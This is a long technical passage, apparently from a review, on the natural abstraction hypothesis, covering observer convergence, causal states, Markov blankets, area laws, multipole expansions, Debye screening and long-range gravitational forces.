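Wentworth replied that observers don't get to choose which groupings to track. Their instruments determine which microstates they can tell apart, and chaos makes all but extremely precise measurements useless for predicting a molecule's later position. In room air, a molecule travels roughly 200 times its own width between collisions, so each collision multiplies a small error in its position by about 200, which removes more than two decimal digits of precision. Predicting its position a millionth of a second ahead, after about 7,000 collisions, would require starting measurements accurate to around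 16,000 digits. With ordinary instruments, observers can choose only whether to discard even more information than pressure, volume and temperature do.

Soto then restated his point in a form that Wentworth accepted. An observer's senses limit what it can distinguish, and pressure, volume and temperature summarize what a particular set of senses reveals. An observer with different senses might need a different summary. If a summary is only needed to predict one chosen quantity, it may also depend on the observer's goals.

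Each of them was partly right. A summary can contain everything you know about a quantity and still be useless for predicting it, because you know almost nothing about it. The person looking for the molecule would do no better with any other summary, but has no reason to keep track of the pressure.

Wentworth still expected capable observers to agree in practice. He compared their situation to a board game in which players learn how to win only late in the game, so early on they benefit from collecting resources and information useful for many possible aims. An agent in that position learns many natural abstractions and can pick up others when it needs them. Soto added that observers can extend their senses with instruments such as thermal cameras, so even those that start out different may end up tracking nearly the same things. He found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments.

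In his 2025 update, John Wentworth made the stronger claim that the summary of a gas is the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, provided that the observer has some uncertainty about the starting state and a short time passes. Sharper senses then only delay when the three numbers become the best summary. For a single molecule the delay is very short, since ten extra digits of precision last for about four collisions.

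The delay can matter for larger patterns. When a sound wave crosses a room, what a microphone has just recorded helps predict what it will record in the next hundredth of a second. A slow pressure gauge on the wall never registers the wave, so predicting its readings calls for a different summary of the same air.

### Four conditions for agreement

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) goes further and argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. This challenges the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide range of observers will converge on the same summaries. Suppose two systems explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, and only the first forms a concept of blue. Defenders of the hypothesis would probably attribute this to the camera and not count it as evidence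 against their view. They would also make allowances for someone who has no concept of a laptop because they have never seen one, and for a tarantula that learns nothing from lectures on Bulgarian history. So the hypothesis seems to require observers with similar senses, surroundings and mental limits.

A fourth condition is similar goals, as a game illustrates. The player moves a cursor over a 6-by-6 grid and can flip pixels between black and white. It earns a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but a program that has to be short will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". A second player with the same limits earns points for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the central 4-by-4 square, so it will use "rim" and "centre" instead.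 These categories are unrelated to the first player's, since four ninths of the pixels in each half are central and knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help you guess whether it is central.

The game shows that goals can determine concepts in some worlds, but it is weak evidence about ours. Its pixels start out random and don't affect one another, so different parts of the grid share no information and their only natural latent is a constant. The theory gives no reason to expect agreement in such a world. One commenter noted that if both players used the same board, each would need to know the other's categories to predict the other's moves.

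If the hypothesis needs all four conditions, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions. A defender replied in the comments that only the surroundings have to be similar, and that a failure to converge among systems with different goals and constraints would be a standard way to falsify the hypothesis. The defender argued that systems with different senses must be more capable before they converge, just as people came to use infrared and radio waves they cannot see. But the defender did require that the systems' circumstances reward general-purpose capability and that the systems achieve it.

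The hypothesis is then testable only if someone can measure general capability without looking at a system's concepts. The defender also said that full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. By that standard, anyone could dismiss a system that lacked a natural abstraction as not general enough.

Another of the defender's predictions avoids this problem. If the natural abstractions form a discrete set, even weak agents should use concepts from that set, not ones in between. For the gear, they should use speed or temperature, but not arbitrary weighted sums of the two. This prediction could clearly fail, though it goes beyond what the theorems establish.

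The defender did not claim that unnatural concepts are impossible to use. A system could simulate every particle instead, but this would take enormous computing power or data. People can also learn unfamiliar concepts, such as the meaning of a honeybee's dance. *Abstractions are not Natural* counters that this took years of deliberate study, which is very different from converging naturally.

### Which questions a summary has to answer

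Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, builds the observer's questions into the definition. An abstraction is a small set of numbers, a, for answering a set of queries about a system. To answer a query from a alone, you use the probability distribution m(a), which has the highest entropy of all those consistent with a. The abstraction's loss is

L = Σ p(Q) D[Q(p) ‖ Q(m(a))],

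where p is the system's true distribution, D is the relative entropy between the true and predicted answers, and p(Q) is the weight given to query Q. A loss of zero means that the abstraction answers every query as well as the full distribution would. The weights depend on who is asking, so different observers can have different best abstractions. Millidge still suspects that some are natural because they help with many queries, since random interactions tend to preserve certain kinds of information and lose others.

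Soto doubted that counting the questions a summary helps answer could single out natural abstractions. Suppose a system has a million equally likely microstates, and consider every yes-or-no question whose answer is yes for exactly half of them. Relabelling the microstates can turn any of these questions into any other, so each one is informative about equally many of the rest. "Is the pressure above its median?" therefore scores no better than "Is the microstate on this arbitrary list?" Pressure stands out only if someone restricts the questions, for example to those that ordinary instruments can answer.

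Margot Stakenborg, whose background is in physics and the philosophy of physics, argued in February 2026 that even the theory of gases depends on choices that physics doesn't determine. Boltzmann's entropy counts the microstates that fit a large-scale description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many microstates, and physicists have to divide them into cells and count the cells. Classical mechanics doesn't fix the size of the cells. The exact entropy, calculated without cells, never changes as an isolated gas evolves, so the familiar increase of entropy appears only in a coarser description.

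The size of the cells affects the entropy but not the temperature or pressure. For a fixed number of molecules, halving the width of every cell adds the same amount to the entropy at any energy and volume, and temperature and pressure depend only on how entropy changes with energy and volume. But someone still has to choose which large-scale variables to use, however small the cells are.

Stakenborg also offers a different explanation for the similar representations in separately trained neural networks, which Wentworth and Lorell cite as evidence of convergence. The networks mostly learn from photographs people chose to take and text people wrote, so they may be converging on a human view of the world. She suggests that networks trained only on quantum simulations or cosmological data might form quite different concepts. If they did, the convergence seen so far would be much weaker evidence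 for step 8.

### Macrostates that predict their own future

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore take a middle position. A macrostate is a set of microstates that a large-scale description treats as the same. In their account, the observer chooses what to measure, and the physics then determines the macrostates.

The construction starts with a record of the observer's measurements over time. Two past records belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for all future measurements. Causal states keep all the information the record gives about the future. Any other grouping that does this is a finer version of the causal states, apart from cases of zero probability. So the choice of measurements determines a unique coarsest grouping that predicts them as well as possible. In the vocabulary of natural latents, the causal state is the smallest summary of the past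 that mediates between past and future.

For a gas near equilibrium, pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict their own future values. An iron magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on which fields it has been in before, so to predict the response, an observer who measures the field also needs its history or the current magnetization. Other measurements include unnecessary detail. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals are the same at both ends, so recording which end points up adds nothing. And if you measure the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, one year's values won't help you predict the next year's, so for prediction all the states merge into one.

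Shalizi and Moore also compare how efficiently different descriptions predict themselves. For a cubic centimetre of argon in equilibrium, they calculate that specifying the fluctuating internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help predict its value a millisecond later, an efficiency of 87 percent. Specifying the microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help predict it even a nanosecond ahead. This gives an objective reason to prefer the large-scale description, but they still conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions." They also admit they can't explain why temperature is a good variable for almost every kind of system, which a theory of natural abstractions would need to explain.

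*Macroscopic states and operations* (Bai, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) defines macrostates as the states that someone can infer from macroscopic measurements alone.

A summary that must predict its own future can differ from one that must be redundant. In a sharp photograph of the turning gear, every large enough patch of metal shows the gear's angle, and once you know the angle, the remaining jitter in distant patches is nearly independent. The angle is therefore a natural latent across the patches, but it isn't enough to predict the next photograph. A gear photographed at 10, 12 and then 14 degrees is about to reach 16, while one photographed at 18, 16 and then 14 is about to reach 12. Shalizi and Moore's criterion puts these records in different states, so its summary must include the speed and direction of rotation as well as the angle.

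The line of careless clerks shows another kind of difference, in which information can be essential for predicting the next step but useless far away. Each note predicts the next one as well as the whole history would, so the current note is a complete macrostate containing one bit. But the coin toss and the tenth note share less than 0.01 bits, so almost nothing is redundant between them.

### Existence, access and use

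The dispute mixes three separate claims about information: that it exists independently of observers, that every observer can access it, and that every observer will use it. The Earth's magnetic field shows that information can exist without being accessible to every observer, and can be accessible without being used. The field points a compass needle north almost anywhere on the surface, whether or not anyone is looking. Some migrating birds can sense the field, but people had to invent the compass to detect it. Most people now have a compass in their phones but rarely use it.

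The locality argument most strongly supports the existence claim. Once you fix a probability distribution over microstates and a division of the system into parts, the information the parts share doesn't depend on anyone's senses. Where that distribution comes from is a separate question. *Abstractions are not Natural* treats existence as a claim a defender could keep while giving up convergence. It points out that general relativity might be the correct way to think about gravity even though some agents would never need more than Newton's laws.

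The argument partly supports the claim that observers can access the same information. Redundant information is easier to find because it is available in many places, but an observer still needs a suitable sensor. Identical light can reach the two cameras, but only one of them records its colour.

The argument gives little support to the claim that observers will use the summaries, which depends on the added premises in steps 7 and 8 about what observers need and how much they can store. Concepts that depend on a particular kind of mind also cause trouble for this claim. A reader of Wentworth's 2025 update gave love and humour as likely examples. Even an ordinary word like "contaminate" implies someone with preferences about what should be kept out.

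### What the translatability theorem assumes

The 2025 theorem comes closest to proving step 8, but Wentworth and Lorell prove it only for agents who already agree on the probabilities of what they observe and on how to divide it into parts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains the first requirement in terms of bets. Whenever Alice and Bob bet on something they can both observe, their odds are about the same. They may still explain what they observe very differently. Alice might think a series of numbers comes from a biased die, while Bob models it with a complicated neural network.

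The two cameras don't meet this requirement for colour, because the second system has no colour observations to assign probabilities to. The theorem allows each agent to also have observables the other lacks, so it can still apply to the brightness of each patch, which both cameras record. But it then gives no guarantee about the concept of blue.

Agents who agree on the probabilities can still have different summaries if they divide the world differently. If two coins are tossed and each result is recorded perfectly, there are four observables, the two tosses and the two records. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every outcome. Alice puts the tosses in one part and the records in the other. Her two parts contain the same information, so the natural latent consists of both results, which is 2 bits. Bob puts each toss together with its own record. His two parts are independent, so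 the natural latent is a constant, with no information. The theorem can't relate their summaries, because Bob's doesn't explain the connection between Alice's parts.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents. The agents would still have to work out which word goes with which parts. Two people pointing at the same apple can do this easily, because their eyes and brains already divide the scene in much the same way.

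## How much follows from local interaction alone

Physics might divide the world into parts regardless of how observers perceive or think about it. If things act directly only on their neighbours, all influence on a region must cross its boundary. Steps 1 and 2 of the locality argument rest on this idea. How much follows from it depends on what "local" means, and physicists use the word for at least three properties.

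### Three meanings of locality

One consequence of local interaction is a limit on how fast influence can travel. In relativity, no influence travels faster than light, and in practice the limit is often much lower. *Speed limits and locality in many-body quantum dynamics* (Chen, Lucas and Yin, 2023) gives the example of an orchestra, whose sound travels at about a millionth of the speed of light.

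Models of solids often place atoms on a grid, or lattice, and let each atom act only on nearby ones. These models have no speed of light built in, so correlations could in principle spread arbitrarily fast, as *Quantum spin systems on infinite lattices* (2013) explains. Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved in 1972 that a speed limit emerges anyway. For two atoms a distance L apart, Chen and colleagues write the result as

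‖[A(t), B]‖ ≤ e^{μ(vt − L)}.

Here B is a disturbance of one atom, and A(t) is a measurement of the other after time t. The left-hand side measures how much the disturbance can affect the measurement. The constants μ and v depend on the model but not on L or t. The bound becomes tiny once L is well beyond vt. When L exceeds vt by 100/μ, the effect is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The true speed may be much lower than v. *Tightening the Lieb-Robinson Bound in Locally-Interacting Systems* (Wang and Hazzard, 2019) lowered earlier estimates of v by a factor of about ten in some standard models.

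A small amount of influence can get past this limit, unlike the strict limit in relativity. The same is true of ordinary heat flow. Suppose one cubicle in a very long row, like the row in the discussion of Simon, starts a degree warmer than the rest. After one time unit, the cubicle twenty places away has warmed by about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ degrees, which is above zero but far too little to measure.

A system's energy can also be local, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only a few neighbouring sites. Many real forces, including gravity and the forces between electric charges, act over longer distances.

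Finally, "local" can describe a causal graph with no long arrows, like the one for the patches of metal in the gear. Such a graph implies an exact speed limit, because influence moves at most one patch per time step. Short-range energy terms imply only an approximate limit, the Lieb-Robinson bound. Neither limit restricts how much information eventually arrives.

### Markov blankets in equilibrium

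Short-range energy terms lead directly to Markov blankets when a system is in thermal equilibrium. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, each site on a lattice points up or down. Two neighbouring sites have lower energy when they point the same way. In equilibrium at temperature T, an arrangement with energy E has probability proportional to e^{−E/kT}, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

Let A be the inside of a block, B a shell of sites around it, and C everything outside the shell. No site in A is next to a site in C, so the energy splits into one part that involves only A and B and another that involves only B and C. The probability therefore becomes a product:

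p(A,B,C) ∝ e^{−E₁(A,B)/kT} × e^{−E₂(B,C)/kT}.

Once you know B, the first factor depends only on A and the second only on C, so A and C are independent. The shell is an exact Markov blanket at every temperature above zero.

The Hammersley–Clifford theorem adds the converse. If every arrangement has a positive probability, a distribution has this blanket property for a given network exactly when it has the form above, with energy terms that each involve only sites directly linked to one another. *Improved estimate of local Markovianity for quantum Gibbs states* (Yang, 2026) takes this theorem as the starting point for quantum versions.

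Without the positivity condition, testing pairs of sites can miss links that the network needs. Suppose three sites always match, and are equally likely to be all up or all down. Any two of them are independent once you know the third, so testing each pair suggests that the network needs no links. But a network without links would make all three sites independent, and these always match. If mismatches had even a small probability, at least one pair would fail the test. Chen and Rouzé (2025), in *Quantum Gibbs states are locally Markovian*, note that for positive distributions, the blanket property for single pairs is equivalent to the blanket property for regions of any size.

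For step 4, positivity also means that the only deterministic constraints between layers are trivial. In an Ising magnet, each step from one separate layer to the next therefore loses some of the remaining information, so information can survive over long distances only through the loophole in the Telephone Theorem.

### Why a changing system needs a longer record

In a changing system, a snapshot of the shell generally isn't enough to screen off the inside from the outside. Suppose someone knocks a tooth of the steel gear hard enough to dent it. Sound crosses steel at about five kilometres per second, so the pulse reaches a shell two centimetres away in four microseconds and then moves on. A snapshot of the shell taken just afterwards may contain no trace of the knock, but the dent inside and the pulse outside are both evidence of it, so the two sides are still related once you know the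 snapshot. A complete history of the shell includes the passing pulse, so it can screen off one side from the other.

The shell also has to be at least two patches thick, so that no single patch receives pushes from both sides. If one did, its motion would depend on the total push, and someone who knew that total could work out the outside push from the inside one. Knowing the patch's motion would therefore link the two sides.

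The record must also go back to a time when the shell's state screened off the two sides from each other. If two copies of a newspaper are already on opposite sides of the shell when recording begins, the shell's recorded history won't explain why they match.

A snapshot of a thick shell can sometimes nearly be a blanket. *Conditional Mutual Information and Information-Theoretic Phases of Decohered Gibbs States* (2025) proves this for a hot classical system in equilibrium after random noise has altered each site of the shell independently. The altered shell no longer screens off the inside from the outside exactly, but the information they still share, given the altered shell, falls exponentially with the distance between them.

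### From a volume to a surface

Once a shell screens off the inside, a limit on shared information follows in one line. Let X be the inside, S the record of the shell and Y the outside. They form a Markov chain X → S → Y, so

I(X;Y) ≤ I(S;Y) ≤ H(S).

The first inequality is the data-processing inequality, and the second holds because a record can't provide more information than it contains. Wolf, Verstraete and colleagues derive this limit for classical systems in equilibrium in *Area laws in quantum systems* (2007). They use the block's own outermost sites as the shell, so the shared information is at most the number of those sites times the logarithm of the number of states each can take. Physicists call a limit of this kind an *area law*.

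A cube one centimetre wide, with two-state sites 0.1 nanometres apart, has 10⁸ sites along each edge, so it contains 10²⁴ sites and can hold 10²⁴ bits. Its six faces have about 6 × 10¹⁶ sites, so it can share at most about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits with everything outside.

This is a reduction by a factor of about 17 million, but 6 × 10¹⁶ bits would still fill 7,500 one-terabyte drives. Local interactions could transmit nearly all of these bits, for example if the cube sat in a mould that copied the state of every surface site. The locality argument needs a reduction to a few numbers, and locality alone only reduces a volume to a surface.

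The limit is weaker still for a changing system. Because the shell's record grows with time, locality limits how fast information can leave a region, but not how much can eventually leave. Suppose each surface site can change state every 10⁻¹³ seconds, roughly the time of one atomic vibration. After 1.7 microseconds, the history of the surface could hold 10²⁴ bits, as much as the whole cube. From then on, the bound allows all the information inside to reach the outside, just as a memory stick can transfer its entire contents through a narrow plug given enough time.

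Some systems outside equilibrium still obey an area law. *Rapid mixing implies exponential decay of correlations* (2013) proves one for the steady states of certain local, noisy processes. But reaching a steady state isn't enough, since *Area law violation for the mutual information in a nonequilibrium steady state* (2013) describes one that violates the law.

### The quantum version

A shell in a quantum system generally doesn't screen off its inside from the outside exactly, even in equilibrium. Wolf and colleagues derive a limit without assuming exact screening, from the fact that a system in equilibrium has the lowest possible free energy, which is its energy minus temperature times entropy.

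They compare the real state of two neighbouring regions with an imaginary one. Each region looks the same on its own in both states, but the imaginary state has no correlations between the regions. Removing the correlations raises the entropy by exactly the mutual information. It can change the energy only through the interactions that cross the boundary. The real state has the lower free energy, so the mutual information can't exceed this change in boundary energy divided by kT. If sites interact in pairs, the result is

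I(A;B) ≤ 2‖h‖ |∂A| / kT,

where ‖h‖ is the strength of the strongest interaction across the boundary and |∂A| is the number of boundary sites. This formula measures information in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. If the interaction is one percent as strong as kT, each boundary site contributes at most 0.03 bits, and the one-centimetre cube can share at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bits with its surroundings.

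The bound weakens as the system cools and disappears at absolute zero. At that temperature, some quantum systems at a critical point, on the edge of changing from one phase to another, exceed the area law by a logarithmic factor. This excess is absent at any temperature above zero. Experiments also support area laws. *Observation of area laws in an interacting quantum field simulator* (2025) reports that mutual information did not grow with volume, grew more slowly than the boundary, and fell quickly as the regions moved apart.

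Approximate blankets exist too. Chen and Rouzé prove that at any temperature above zero, two regions share exponentially less information as the shell between them gets thicker, given the state of that shell. But their bound also grows exponentially with the size of the smaller region. Yang verified a proof, found by the AI model GPT-6 Astra Pro, of a better bound that grows exponentially with the size of one region's boundary instead. If the constants in this bound are about equal, the shell around the one-centimetre cube would still have to be about 6,000 kilometres thick before the bound guaranteed anything. This probably reflects the difficulty of the proof more than the behaviour of real shells.

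### What decay of correlations adds

The area law limits the total information a region shares with its surroundings, including the sites that touch it. Distant regions often share much less, because correlations weaken with distance. At high temperature, Kim, Yang and Lee (2026), in *High-temperature Gibbs states are uniformly Markovian and trivial*, prove that two regions a distance r apart satisfy

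I(A;C) ≤ K × min(|∂A|, |∂C|) × e^{−r/R},

where R is the range of the interactions and K is a constant that depends on the temperature and the strength of the interactions. For two-state sites that interact in pairs, the theorem applies when kT is more than about 2,900 times the total interaction strength at each site. K is then below about 0.18. If sites interact only with their nearest neighbours, everything more than four nanometres from the one-centimetre cube shares less than one nat with it.

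In this model, practically nothing about the cube reaches a distant observer, whereas the locality argument requires that the observer end up with a few useful numbers, such as the cube's temperature. The formula for the probabilities already assumes a known temperature, so only the random fluctuations around it remain to be learned.

A few shared numbers can come from a common unknown instead. Suppose the sites don't interact, but an outside magnetic field of unknown strength gives each of them the same chance of pointing up. If all values of that chance are equally likely, the calculation is the same as for Carol's two batches of coin flips. Two blocks of 10²³ sites share about 37 bits at any distance, all of them about that chance. The bound from Kim and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the field is known.

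The same local rule can lead to very different amounts of long-range information. In a hot two-dimensional Ising magnet, distant regions are almost independent. In a cold one, most sites point the same way, so two large distant regions share about one bit, the direction of the majority. At the critical temperature, the correlation between two sites falls only as the distance to the power −1/4, so the distance must grow ten-thousandfold for the correlation to fall tenfold. Kim and colleagues point out that this slow decline rules out an exponential decay of mutual information. The shell is still an exact blanket in all three cases. Yang stresses that the blanket property is different from the decay of correlations and survives a phase transition. Step 2 can therefore hold exactly without determining what information reaches a distant observer.

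Correlations between pairs of sites can also miss shared information. Suppose one region contains two fair coins and another contains a note of whether they match. The note is independent of each coin, but it carries one bit about the two together. Wolf and colleagues therefore define the correlation length using mutual information. It is the smallest gap between a region and its surroundings that reduces their mutual information to less than half its value with no gap, whatever the size of the region. If this length is finite, an area law follows. Some critical systems also obey an area law, even though their correlation length is infinite.

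### Whether locality selects the variables

So far, the parts have been patches of space. But the same system can be described by other variables, and the information those variables share with each other may be different. Chan, Lang and Jenner give an example with two particles that are either both left of some point or both right of it. The particles' positions share information, but their centre of mass and separation need not, even though the two descriptions are equivalent.

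Suppose two beads on a wire are joined by an elastic thread. The centre of the pair is uncertain by 10 centimetres and the separation by 2 centimetres, and these uncertainties are independent and follow bell curves. The positions of the two beads then share about 2.3 bits of information, while the centre and separation share none. If instead the positions are independent, one uncertain by 10 centimetres and the other by 2, the centre and separation share about 1.4 bits.

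Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to "slice it up". He thought it would make no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and he pointed out that an observer's senses don't usually mix them either. Observers can still describe each patch in their own way, but he argued that this is harmless. That is true for mutual information, because relabelling the states within a patch doesn't change how much information the patch shares with others.

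Jenner doubted that every reasonable change of variables works patch by patch. Physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's position relative to that centre, a change of variables that involves all the particles at once. He also pointed out that many overlapping local changes can add up to one that involves many variables. For example, swapping the contents of neighbouring sites is a local change, but enough swaps can move a site's contents across the cube.

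Part of Wentworth's reply survives this objection. If a change of variables mixes only sites within a micrometre of one another, it can only blur the edges of two regions a metre apart, so the information the regions share will hardly change unless it is concentrated at those edges. But this argument doesn't cover a centre of mass, which depends on every particle, however far apart they are.

The wave patterns in the row of a hundred cubicles raise a further difficulty. Together they describe the row's temperature completely, and none of them affects the others, so a causal graph of the patterns needs only an arrow from each pattern to itself a moment later. The graph of the cubicles needs more arrows because neighbours also affect one another. Someone looking for the variables with the fewest direct influences would therefore choose the waves, even though each wave extends over the entire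 row.

The waves are independent only because the heat flow in this model is exactly proportional to the temperature difference. If the walls conducted heat slightly better when warm, each wave would affect many others, while each cubicle would still affect only its neighbours. Most real materials deviate from proportionality in some way like this, which favours Wentworth's patches as an exact description. But the deviations are often small enough that physicists use waves anyway. An observer who treats the waves as the parts of the row may find almost no shared information where an observer using cubicles finds a lot.

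## Gravity, electric forces and fields

Newton's law of gravity seems to contradict the premise that things act directly only on their neighbours, because under it every body pulls instantly on every other, however far apart they are. Coulomb's law for electric charges has the same form. If someone moves a heavy lead ball across a sealed steel room, a sensitive enough pendulum outside will shift slightly. The pull doesn't travel through the atoms of the wall, so a complete record of what those atoms did would not in general screen off the ball from the pendulum.

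The same problem arises in equilibrium. In the Ising magnet, a shell of sites is a Markov blanket because no energy term links the inside directly to the outside. Coulomb's law adds such a term for every pair of charges on opposite sides of the shell, so the probability no longer splits into one factor for each side.

### Fields as part of each layer

The standard reply is that the influence travels through a field. A charge affects the electric field next to it, each patch of field affects the neighbouring patches, and a distant charge responds only to the field at its own position. Changes in the electric field travel at the speed of light, and in Einstein's theory so do changes in gravity. A change in the Sun's pull would take about eight minutes to reach the Earth. If each layer includes the values of the fields as well as the state of the matter, it records every influence that passes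 through it, and step 2 holds again.

This also works in equilibrium. *Local Simulation Algorithms for Coulombic Interactions* gives the electric field **E** an energy of ε₀E²/2 per unit volume, where ε₀ is a constant of nature, and requires Gauss's law at every point:

div **E** = ρ/ε₀.

Here ρ is the density of charge, and div **E** measures how much the field spreads out from a point. If the field is otherwise free to vary, the charges have exactly the same relative probabilities as under Coulomb's law. *Improved Local Lattice Approach for Coulombic Simulations* attributes the apparent action at a distance to a choice of gauge, one of several equivalent ways of describing the same electromagnetic field.

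On a lattice, each link between neighbouring sites has its own field value. Each energy term involves one link, and each Gauss condition involves one site and the links that meet there. A shell that includes both the charges and the field values is therefore an exact Markov blanket. The local description also reduces computation. Under Coulomb's law, a simulation that moves one of N charges has to recalculate its interaction with all the others. The method in *Dynamics of a Local Algorithm for Simulating Coulomb Interactions* needs a fixed amount of computation per move, regardless of N.

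Physicists have reasons to believe in fields besides wanting a local theory. Fields store energy, instruments can measure them in empty space, and their effects arrive with a delay. This evidence answers the possible objection that anyone can make a theory local by inventing enough variables to fill the gaps.

The reply means that the layers can carry more information. A cubic lattice has three links for every site, and each link has a field value that can be any real number. The area law's limit on the information that can leave a region comes from counting the possible states of the region's boundary. A real number has infinitely many possible values, so the count gives no limit unless something restricts the field's precision. The layers also now include empty space, which can carry a lot of information, since light is a changing electromagnetic field and can transmit detailed images.

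### Reading a charge from any surface

Although fields can carry a lot of information, the laws they obey sometimes favour very short summaries. Adding up Gauss's law over a volume gives

Q = ε₀ ∮ **E** · d**A**,

where Q is the total charge inside a closed surface and the integral adds up the field passing outwards through it. For example, a charge of one nanocoulomb produces a field of 899 volts per metre at a distance of 10 centimetres and 8.99 volts per metre at one metre. Spheres of those sizes have areas of 0.126 and 12.6 square metres. Multiplying field by area gives 113 volt-metres in both cases, and multiplying that by ε₀ gives back one nanocoulomb.

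The electric flux is the same through any two closed surfaces around the charge, as long as no other charge lies between them. This is the kind of exact, deterministic constraint that the Telephone Theorem associates with perfect conservation. In the Ising magnet, such constraints had to be trivial because every arrangement had a positive probability. Gauss's law assigns zero probability to most combinations of charges and field values, so a nontrivial constraint is possible. Newtonian gravity obeys the same law with mass in place of charge.

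The constraint applies to the whole surface. Charges outside it also contribute to the field at each patch, and their contributions cancel only when added up over the whole surface. So someone who measures the field at one small patch can work out the enclosed charge only if they know what else is nearby.

### How distance shortens the description

The charge is the first term in a longer description called the *multipole expansion*. Outside a body whose charges don't move, the electric potential V is

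V = Σₗ (1/rˡ⁺¹) Σₘ qₗₘ Yₗₘ,

where r is the distance from the centre of the body, l runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on, and m runs from −l to l. The Y's are fixed patterns over the directions in space, the same for every body. The q's, called multipole moments, contain everything the outside potential reveals about this particular body. There is one number of order 0, which is proportional to the total charge. There are three of order 1, five of order 2, and 2l + 1 of order l.

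In a body of radius a whose total charge Q is all of one sign, the moments of order l are at most about Q × aˡ. At distance r, the order-l term in the potential is therefore at most about (a/r)ˡ times the first term, or 10⁻ˡ times at a distance of 10a. At that distance, an instrument that can resolve one part in a million of the potential can detect terms only up to order 6, which have at most 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 11 + 13 = 49 numbers. Since the higher terms are close to the limit of detection, all 49 numbers together carry only about 300 bits.

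| Distance from the body | Highest order detectable | Numbers needed at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | 19 | 400 |
| 10a | 6 | 49 |
| 100a | 3 | 16 |
| 1,000a | 2 | 9 |
| 10,000,000a | 0 | 1 |

The same expansion holds for gravity, and it explains why the astronomer in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* can replace a distant star with its total mass and centre of mass. Those four numbers (one for mass, three for position) contain the same information as the order-0 and order-1 terms. The Sun's radius is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ of the distance to the nearest star, so from there the order-2 term would be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the whole.

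The calculation involves no randomness. The fine detail becomes faint at a distance because its contributions nearly cancel, not because noise destroys it. It is lost only to an observer with limited precision, as in Simon's building, where a perfect thermometer could have recovered the starting temperatures. Step 5, which says that what survives is small, can therefore hold without step 3.

Geometry also removes some information completely. A solid uniform ball and a uniform spherical shell of the same mass have identical gravity outside them, so even a perfect instrument there could not distinguish them by their pull. Many different bodies share the same moments, because the moments describe a pattern over the surface of a sphere, while a body fills a volume.

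Observers on different sides of the body can recover the same moments if they survey a whole surface around it. With perfect precision, a small patch of empty space would be enough, because the potential in any such patch determines the potential everywhere outside the body. But small measurement errors grow enormously when extrapolated from the patch, so a single distant observer can usually measure only the lowest-order moments. The expansion also assumes that the body isn't changing. A changing body can emit waves, whose strength falls more slowly with distance than the higher static terms do.

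### Screening by mobile charges

In matter that contains mobile charges, the field of an extra charge often disappears over a much shorter distance. In a plasma, a gas of free electrons and positive ions, an extra positive charge attracts electrons and repels ions. This creates a surrounding cloud with an equal and opposite charge. A sphere large enough to contain the extra charge and its cloud encloses almost no net charge, so by Gauss's law the average outward field at its surface is almost zero.

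Campa, Dauxois and Ruffo (2009), in *Statistical mechanics and dynamics of solvable models with long-range interactions*, give the effective potential between two charges as proportional to e^{−r/ℓ}/r. The distance ℓ is called the *Debye length*:

ℓ = √(ε₀kT / 2ne²),

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, n is the density of electrons and e is the charge of one electron. Part of the ionosphere, high in the Earth's atmosphere, has about 10¹² electrons per cubic metre at about 1,000 kelvin. The top of the fraction is then about 1.22 × 10⁻³¹ and the bottom 5.13 × 10⁻²⁶ in standard units, so ℓ is about 1.5 millimetres. Ten centimetres away, a charge's effect on the average potential is about 7 × 10⁻²⁹ of what it would be in empty space.

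Charge is still conserved. The electrons in the cloud came from elsewhere in the plasma, and in an isolated plasma the excess positive charge ends up at the outer boundary. Someone outside can still measure the total charge but can't tell where in the plasma the extra charge is.

Campa and colleagues report rigorous proofs of screening for plasmas with low density and high temperature. They infer that such plasmas should behave like ordinary systems with short-range forces. Screening lets the locality argument apply to much of everyday matter, where positive and negative charges nearly balance. Gravity is not screened in this way because there is no negative mass to cancel the field of positive mass.

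### Why temperature can fail as a summary

Campa and colleagues call a force long-range if its potential falls with distance as 1/rᵅ and α is no larger than the number of dimensions of space. Gravity easily meets this definition, since α = 1 in three dimensions. For a star at the centre of a uniform ball of stars, each other star's potential falls as 1/r, but the number of stars at distance r grows as r², so three quarters of the central star's gravitational energy comes from stars more than half the radius away.

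As a result, energy is not *additive*, meaning that the energy of the whole is not even roughly the sum of the energies of its large parts. In a gas with short-range forces, the interaction energy between two halves comes only from their common surface and becomes negligible relative to the total as the system grows. But doubling the mass of a uniform ball of gravitating matter at the same density multiplies its gravitational energy by about 3.2.

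This undermines the usual reason for treating temperature as a good summary. The standard derivation divides an isolated system into a small part and a large remainder, and assumes that their energies add up to the total. It follows that the remainder affects the small part's probabilities only through its temperature. The derivation fails if the energies don't add up in this way.

Self-gravitating systems can also have a negative *specific heat*, meaning they get hotter when they lose energy. If a star cluster is in a steady state, its kinetic energy K and potential energy U satisfy 2K + U = 0, so its total energy is K + U = −K. If K is 1 unit, U is −2 and the total is −1. If the cluster then loses 0.1 units, the total falls to −1.1, so K has to rise to 1.1. The stars now move faster on average, which is what it means for the cluster to be hotter. If two such clusters exchanged heat, the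 hotter one would lose energy and get hotter still, while the cooler one would gain energy and get cooler. Their temperatures would move further apart, unlike those of the rooms in Simon's building, which approach a common temperature.

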